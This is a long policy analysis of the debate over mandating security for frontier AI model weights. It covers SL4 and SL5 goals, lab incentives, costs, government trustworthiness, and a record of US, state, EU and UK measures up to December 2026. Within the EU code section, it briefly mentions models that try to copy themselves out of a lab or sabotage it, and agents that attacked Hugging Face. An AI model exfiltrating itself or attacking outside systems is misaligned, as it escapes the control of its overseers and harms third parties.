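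Sceptics can point out that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. But in a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP judged that well-resourced states could already steal weights and that companies could not prevent it. Both statements can be true if states have not yet tried hard, or if nobody has caught them.

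The timing is just as uncertain. IFP expects foreign states to make weights a priority once a model can fully automate AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect such a model by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI automating more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP also noted that, as of August 2026, tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities.

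If investigators traced a major attack to a stolen model, many sceptics would probably change their minds. A confirmed theft that did little damage over the following years would weaken the case for a mandate, and would be better evidence than the current lack of reported incidents.

One way around the disagreement is to make security duties conditional. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) described company policies that require stronger protection if a model shows a dangerous ability. Painter, policy director at METR, argued that people who think such abilities are far off should have no objection, because the policy requires nothing if they are right. The same reasoning would apply to a law.

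It is hard to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A conditional mandate would therefore have to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive, and the camps would disagree about that for the same reasons as before.

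### Whether companies bear enough of the harm

Supporters of laissez-faire think self-interest gives labs enough incentive to protect their most valuable asset. The other two camps disagree, and the labs' own recent statements suggest that this incentive is insufficient mainly at the higher security levels.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had put the third tier of its safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but warned that the higher tiers might be impossible without collective action. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had previously committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*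 (2025), recommends SL4 for models that reach a first threshold for automating machine learning research, but likewise says that "this must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

In the invented example, the lab declines because most of the harm falls on other people, and a subsidy solves that. Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe a different problem, in which competition deters a lab that might adopt the security measures if its rivals did too. A subsidy solves that only if it covers the lost time as well as the equipment. A common rule addresses it more directly. Mitch and colleagues note that shared requirements make firms less reluctant to invest in security if they trust that their peers face the same standards.

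This is a better argument for a mandate than the claim that companies are careless. But it applies only to expensive measures, since the labs seem willing to pay for the cheaper ones. If a lab reached SL4 with its own money and kept up with its rivals, that would be strong evidence for leaving security to the labs.

### How far security slows research

Opponents of mandates expect them to burden companies heavily, especially small ones. Painter works to get companies to adopt stronger security policies, but his experience supports this concern. He said some companies had reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the proposed requirements might mean halting a 30-person team's work and moving everyone to security.

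SL5 would also restrict the ways large labs can train their models. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would keep the systems that handle the most sensitive weights in enclaves, each within a single building. Staff would have to use encrypted physical media for large transfers between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training runs across distant sites infeasible.

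On the other hand, they expect isolation to cost a lab less as AI takes over more of the research. The lab would then get more of its value from using models internally and less from selling access to them, so it would lose less revenue by keeping its best model off the internet. IFP's observation that leading companies already use more computing power to develop models than to serve customers gives this some support. But a lab still needs revenue to pay for its chips, and investors may not be willing to wait for returns.

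Secure buildings may be relatively affordable. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at enterprise scale. Those figures exclude a full training cluster and the researchers' lost time.

Even Nevo acknowledges "tradeoffs between moving fast and ensuring systems are secure" in the SL5 sprint proposal published by IFP. Nevo says that preparing for SL5 would not slow research, but does not say the same about a later requirement to adopt it.

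A trial could settle much of this disagreement. A lab could have one team work under strict controls for several months and compare its output with that of a similar team working normally. A 5 per cent loss of output would make the objection to a mandate look weak, while a loss of half would alarm even many who support a mandate.

### Whether SL5 is attainable

Views on whether labs can keep out the most capable states do not closely follow the three camps. Nevo and the SL5 Task Force think SL5 is possible if work starts early, while Hendrycks and colleagues thought it implausible that labs could keep such states out. Painter described a debate over whether a company can do so at all, and for how long.

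The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. In 2025, its target was one to three months. Thiergart and colleagues also list technical gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor to keep a model's data private, and chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Even several layers of encryption might not protect a long-distance link from the most capable states.

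Thiergart and colleagues see SL5 mainly as protection for a lab that is close to automating its research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their present course will probably reach that point before they reach SL5. A mandate passed in 2028 that required immediate compliance might therefore be impossible to meet. This is a reason to fund preparation now, whether or not one supports mandates.

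SL4 could still be worthwhile if SL5 proves unattainable, because it is aimed at states' routine operations, which far outnumber their top-priority ones. People who want fewer thefts can therefore support SL4 even if they doubt that SL5 is achievable, but SL4 is much less reassuring to those who think a single theft could decide a war.

The best test of the security measures would be for the NSA to spend a year or more trying to steal the model weights from a pilot facility. If its team succeeded, the designers would know that their measures were inadequate. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the measures were adequate, because a foreign service might have more time or better methods.

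### Whether government can do the job and be trusted with it

Supporters of a mandate point to nuclear power, where the government has long inspected private firms. Supporters of partnership value the government's intelligence and testers but doubt it could regulate a fast-moving industry well. Supporters of laissez-faire expect officials to be slow, leak secrets or abuse their power.

The federal government's record on competence is poor. Mitch and colleagues found that the programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies was so slow that some agencies used services it had not certified. Reviewers found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. A few frontier labs would probably be easier to oversee than thousands of chemical plants, but AI changes much faster.

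Lohn and Painter also differed on how much experience AI companies have with espionage. Lohn described American AI companies as "relative upstarts" that had seldom been the targets of sophisticated espionage. Painter said the security staff at the companies he advised often had deep experience of protecting other systems from foreign states. If Lohn is right, even a mediocre agency could teach the labs something, whereas Painter's view suggests that government could help most by providing money and secret intelligence.

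Trust in government is a separate issue from its competence, because a competent agency may be more dangerous if it misuses its power. IFP's report advises policymakers to avoid creating "a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused", but it also recommends that CAISI and the NSA write guidelines for reaching SL4 or SL5, and that government build a secure cluster to which companies could move sensitive weights in an emergency. These measures would give labs expertise and emergency protection without giving officials a general power to stop their work.

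The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic gives reason both to fear that officials will use any power they have and to hope that a clear statute would restrain them. A statute would restrain them only if Congress also limited the export power, because officials could otherwise use that power alongside the statute.

Belfield proposed first requiring labs to tell the government how they protect their weights, then tightening the rules as AI becomes more capable. This would give the government time to show whether it can handle the information before it gets more power. Several years in which an agency treated competing labs alike and leaked nothing would reassure some opponents of a mandate. Some supporters would stop backing it if the agency leaked a lab's weaknesses or was lenient with a politically connected company.

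### Whether rivals would catch up anyway

If China can soon build an equivalent model, or anyone can download one, stealing a model saves the thief only a few months. Some supporters of open weights and some sceptics of mandates think this is roughly true already. Supporters of strong security reply that a few months could matter enormously, or that the time saved could grow.

IFP put the American lead at about eight months. It expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, so stealing Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April would have saved them about eight months. That is still enough time to do a lot of damage with a hacking tool before defenders repair their systems.

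But Chinese progress is only partly independent. Lohn noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had all accused China of training copies on their models' outputs. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping such distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. The estimate may be high, because it comes from companies that would benefit from action against distillation. IFP also reports the White House's claim that the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips rented through cloud services in Thailand.

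Chinese developers have less need to steal weights while they can still use distillation and rented chips. If the United States closed off both, stealing weights would become one of the few shortcuts left. IFP thought that, in the best case, policy could extend the US lead to more than two years, and a stolen model would then be worth far more than it is now.

The size of the lead after such controls took effect would be good evidence of whether Chinese developers can keep up largely on their own. If it stayed at eight months, the case for expensive protection against China would weaken. The case for keeping a dangerous model from terrorists would remain as strong, unless an open-weight model had the same abilities.

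### Disagreements about values

Two people could agree on every number in the example and still choose different policies.

The positions may differ because people disagree about how much power the state should have. Some might accept a higher risk of theft to keep officials from being able to halt a company's research, while others might fear the company more than the state. IFP warned that a lab with fully automated research could gain economic or persuasive power over everyone else, and Aschenbrenner wanted government in charge partly because he did not trust any chief executive with superintelligence. Evidence about past abuses can inform this choice, but it can't determine how much safety is worth giving up for liberty.

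Researchers also value openness for different reasons. Some value the freedom to publish for its own sake, and would resist secrecy about training methods even if it reliably kept those methods from China. Others value openness only for its results, such as faster research, so better evidence about those results could change their minds.

The disagreement about racing affects the calculation most. The example counts delay as a harm, as a16z and most officials do. But Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. For people who share that aim, a security rule has a second benefit if it slows the leading labs. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.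 IFP took the idea seriously but warned that slowing AI could also delay economic growth and cures for diseases.

The disagreement is partly factual, since it depends on how dangerous fast progress would be. It also depends on judgements that no experiment can settle, such as how to weigh the deaths of people waiting for a cure against a small chance of catastrophe for everyone.

### Disagreements explained by interest

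Both supporters and opponents of stronger security have interests at stake, and some positions are easy to predict from their holders' businesses. Investors in start-ups oppose compliance costs, Meta defends open weights, and labs that want government contracts ask for faster clearances.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Their report calls for public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. It ranks specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and lists protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important priorities. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits to frontier labs, and two of the three own shares in it. Irregular's researchers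 also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings.

Gekker and colleagues disclosed all of this, including that the recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method favoured the company. The conflict remains, but readers can take it into account when judging the recommendations.

Funding can affect positions, as sales can. RAND paid for Mitch and colleagues' comparison partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded a lot of work on the dangers of AI. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings, and the comparison did not recommend a mandate.

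Having an interest in a conclusion does not make it false, but it is a reason to look for confirmation from someone who does not share that interest. A company paid to test labs' defences stands to gain from more testing, but it also knows better than most how often those defences fail. a16z would profit if start-ups faced fewer rules, yet Painter heard the same worry about small teams while helping companies write stricter policies.

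Claims are hardest to confirm when only an interested party holds the information. Anthropic's statement that the highest protections may need collective action is plausible, and RAND had said something similar about SL5, but the statement also helped Anthropic justify loosening its own commitments. Labs know how much their security measures have slowed them down, and a lab that wants to avoid stricter rules has a reason to publish only the worst examples. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, may know of attempted thefts that they cannot reveal without exposing their sources.

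## Which recommendations governments had adopted by December 2026

By December 2026 the US government had promised labs much of the voluntary help they wanted but had published little about what it delivered. It had also withdrawn two rules that dealt directly with model weights. Labs' binding duties come mainly from state legislatures and the European Union, and most of the state duties let each company decide how secure it should be.

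### The record

The statuses in the table have these meanings:

- Adopted: a rule in force or a running programme does most of what the recommendation asked for.
- Partly adopted: a rule in force or a running programme does some of it, or covers only some labs.
- Announced only: government has promised, ordered or drafted the measure, but no public evidence shows it working.
- Reversed: government adopted the measure and later withdrew it.
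- Not adopted: government has done none of these things.

The table covers the US federal government unless a row names a state. Some of the government actions came before the recommendations beside them, so a match is not evidence that the recommendation influenced the action.

| Recommendation | Who made it | Government act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models with the developer's consent | OpenAI, Frontier Model Forum | CAISI agreements; Executive Order 14409 | Adopted |
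| Share threat intelligence with labs | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, IAPS | Presidential memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026; advisory on distillation, September 2026 | Partly adopted |
| Set up an ISAC for AI | Anthropic, CSET | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Announced only |
| Speed up clearances for labs and their staff | Anthropic, OpenAI | NSPM-11 offers help with vetting | Announced only |
| Write security standards for labs | Anthropic, CNAS, IAPS | AI Action Plan; NIST draft | Announced only |
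| Test labs' defences by attacking them | ARI, Nevo | NSPM-11 offers joint exercises | Announced only |
| Put security terms in federal contracts | Anthropic, ARI | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | Partly adopted |
| Fund research towards SL5 | IFP, Nevo | NSPM-11 offers joint research | Announced only |
| Make labs tell government how they protect weights | Belfield | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Reversed |
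| Make labs report thefts and other breaches | CAIP, Lohn | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Partly adopted, by states |
| Control exports of dangerous models | CNAS | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Reversed |
| Treat AI as critical infrastructure | Anthropic, IAPS, CAIP | None | Not adopted |
| Impose a federal security mandate | Harris and colleagues, CAIP, Lohn | None | Not adopted |
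| Run frontier development as a government project | Aschenbrenner, U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | None | Not adopted |

### Two withdrawn rules on weights

The requirement under Executive Order 14110 to describe the security of model weights never became routine. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office. Trump revoked the order that day through Executive Order 14148 and did not replace the reporting requirement. In June 2026 his memorandum NSPM-11 also replaced Biden's 2024 security memorandum, which had made it government policy to protect American AI from foreign spies.

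The second rule, on exports, was the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office. It set worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips and added a new control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. That exemption follows the argument that guarding a model is worthwhile only while it is more capable than any model the public can download.

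The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let companies headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country keep controlled weights abroad without a licence if the storage site met three of the rule's security guidelines. This exception gave the rule its security value, because a licence requirement alone does not prevent theft. The exception did not apply to storage in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced with controlled American chips. It set no conditions for storage inside the United States, so labs that kept their weights there had no security requirements to meet under the rule.

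On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

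The department formally removed the weight control on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Thailand, where Moonshot AI allegedly rented the chips for Kimi K3, and to four other countries. If the rule closes that route, American weights will become more attractive to steal just as the department has dropped its control on them. Dropping the control weakens security only modestly, however, because it covered only copies held abroad and nobody had enforced it.

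The removal of the control left open whether the department can restrict a model's export. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on other provisions. Mayer Brown points out that the department treated a customer's remote use of a model as an export in the letter, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement altogether, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the restrictions had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Labs therefore face no standing export rule written for weights,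 but the department might restrict a model by letter again.

### Help from federal agencies

Six months after the AI Action Plan, its security recommendations had produced few results. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee briefing paper for a congressional hearing, describes funding that followed the plan, including up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories and $75 million for open scientific models. It only repeats the recommendation on standards for high-security data centres. NIST has since produced a draft, which is not binding.

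The plan assigned the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, but the department's cyber agency, CISA, was poorly equipped to build it. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey by an organisation that places experts in federal offices, reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The survey describes CISA's existing partnership with AI companies on cyber defence but no AI-ISAC. It also puts the number of critical infrastructure sectors at 16, the same as before anyone proposed adding AI. The new clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 shares information about software flaws, which helps hospitals and banks as much as AI labs.

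NSPM-11 made the NSA the centre of the effort. It gave the NSA, the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies. The White House wrote only that these partnerships "may include" the kinds of help it listed, so an agency could comply without providing any particular one. The list includes technical support like that given to defence contractors, which could matter a good deal to a lab without military business. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA's web page for what used to be the AI Security Center, describes the centre's purpose as securing AI in national security systems and the defence industry, although its definition of security includes protecting models from theft.

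The US government has publicly provided some of this help. On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA published an advisory on Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models. The advisory gives the kind of threat information labs had asked for, though it covers copying a model through its outputs, not break-ins. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quoted an NSA statement of 8 December that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people". The agency said it was working with the labs on a collective defence.

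The NSA was responding to reports that it had slowed AI research, so it had a reason to emphasise cooperation, and it did not describe what the labs had received. The advisory and the statement justify "partly adopted" for threat intelligence, but neither shows that officials have vetted a lab's researchers, tried to break into a lab or paid for any work on SL5. NSPM-11 provides no money and makes all its instructions subject to available funds. This is a serious weakness for SL5, given what Nevo expected the full data centres to cost.

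Governments have made the most progress on testing models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to do. These tests help officials judge how much harm a stolen model could do, but not how hard it would be to steal. The Commerce Secretary gave CAISI six tasks, which are reproduced in the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's paper. They include evaluating American and foreign models and writing guidelines, but not inspecting a lab's security.

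A government-run project remains the least likely of the fourteen recommendations to be adopted. The closest existing arrangement is the growing cooperation between AI companies and the Energy Department's national laboratories, which developed the atomic bomb. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* identifies opportunities for defence research in this cooperation but warns that it means intellectual property theft would do more damage. The companies still develop their own models, with the laboratories as partners and customers.

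### Defence contracts

Congress has dealt with theft most directly through military purchasing. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it acquires. The framework must address disloyal insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. The neighbouring section requires the department to set a department-wide policy for securing the AI systems the military uses.

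Section 1513 sets no security level and leaves the department to match requirements to risk. It tells the department to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, the certification programme for defence contractors. CMMC's independent assessments have since been suspended, so a framework built on it might rely for some time on companies assessing themselves.

The act counts as partial adoption because it makes a recommendation law for one large customer. Government rules also already apply to the copies of models that run on classified networks. But neither the act nor those rules necessarily cover the cluster where a lab trains its next model. Anthropic's 2025 proposal on contract terms had the same gap, which weakened it.

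The White House has used contracts more forcefully to keep AI models available to the military than to secure them. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum also offers labs help with protecting their models from spies, but labs can decline it.

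### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or copying by outsiders or staff. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

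The law therefore does more than require disclosure, since it makes a company's published promises enforceable. But each company decides what to promise, so a lab could comply by publishing and faithfully carrying out a plan designed to stop only amateur attackers. Labs also have some reason to promise little, because a modest plan is easier to keep. Public criticism may encourage them to promise more, but a framework detailed enough for outsiders to judge would also be useful to an attacker, and the law allows companies to redact it for security.

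SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and quietly used it for espionage. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to report the theft of weights even if no one was hurt.

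New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The shorter deadline does little about thefts that cause no visible harm, because they generally don't qualify as reportable incidents.

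Illinois may go further with its AI Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect in January 2027. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the act requires covered developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access to their weights. Officials can then ask whether the safeguards were good enough, not only whether the company did what it had published. Nee doesn't mention a particular security level, so what counts as good enough may depend on how regulators or courts interpret the duty.

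### Europe and Britain

The European Union has come closest to mandating security. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

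That chapter requires each company to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers other than states. A draft from March 2025 had named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, and the final version describes roughly the same attackers without mentioning SL3. An appendix sets objectives for protecting weights, with measures such as encrypting stored copies, restricting access and checking the backgrounds of people who could gain access. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

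The appendix also covers models that try to copy themselves out of a lab or sabotage it. It thus addressed a threat from inside the network a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about them, even if nobody has been hurt. The chapter does not require developers to protect weights they have published.

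Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of fines gives the code force even though signing is voluntary, because a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirement in some other way. But the code doesn't provide labs with intelligence, clearances or government attack teams, and a company that wanted to go beyond SL3 would need that help from a national government.

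Britain has relied on guidance and cooperation. Its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, has 13 voluntary principles, including one to identify, track and protect assets such as models and data. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers, much as CAISI does. Britain also designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which entitles their operators to more government support during an attack. The designation resembles what IAPS wanted for American AI, but it applies to the buildings, not the companies that develop models in them.

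| Measure | Takes effect | What it requires for model security | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow the company's own practices for unreleased weights | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, as in California | None |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027 | Adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access | None in Nee's account |
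| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2026 | On signing, December 2025 | Meet a framework for AI the military acquires | Left to the Defense Department |
| EU code of practice | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | State which attackers to stop and meet listed objectives | Roughly SL3, though not by name |
| British AI cyber code | January 2025, voluntary | Identify, track and protect models and data | None |

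None of these measures requires protection against the most capable states. The people most worried about Chinese espionage have drawn governments' attention to the threat, but labs have no legal duty to withstand it.

### What got through

The proposals that advanced furthest in Washington were those an agency could carry out under existing powers, at little cost and with the company's consent, such as CAISI's testing agreements and the advisory on distillation. Proposals that needed Congress to create a regulator or provide a lot of money made no progress. Security terms for defence suppliers did advance, as Congress could add them to a bill it passes every year. State legislators succeeded in requiring published frameworks and incident reports after SB 1047, which included audits and a shutdown requirement, had failed.

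The proposals governments adopted weren't necessarily the most useful. An agreement to test models was easy to reach partly because it didn't change the lab's own security. RAND's experts and Nevo thought that stopping a determined state would take years of preparation, and there is less public evidence of government action on this than on anything else proposed.

### Where secrecy prevents a verdict

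Several of the "announced only" entries could be wrong. The NSA may already be attacking labs' networks to test them, or briefing cleared staff every week, and both the agency and the labs would have good reason to keep quiet. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

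Secrecy could also conceal obligations. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's dealings with labs over encryption to "a secret regulatory regime". The public record does not show whether officials privately make better security a condition of approving a release. If they do, labs may be subject to something close to a mandate that no legislature has passed. If officials ask for nothing, the partnerships might amount to a few meetings.

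Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, but the government could still publish how many labs it has tested and how many serious flaws the labs left unrepaired after 90 days. A confidential report to the congressional intelligence committees would carry less risk, because there are so few frontier labs that even published totals might help a foreign intelligence service guess which one to attack. The report would also let someone outside the executive branch check whether the promised help exists.
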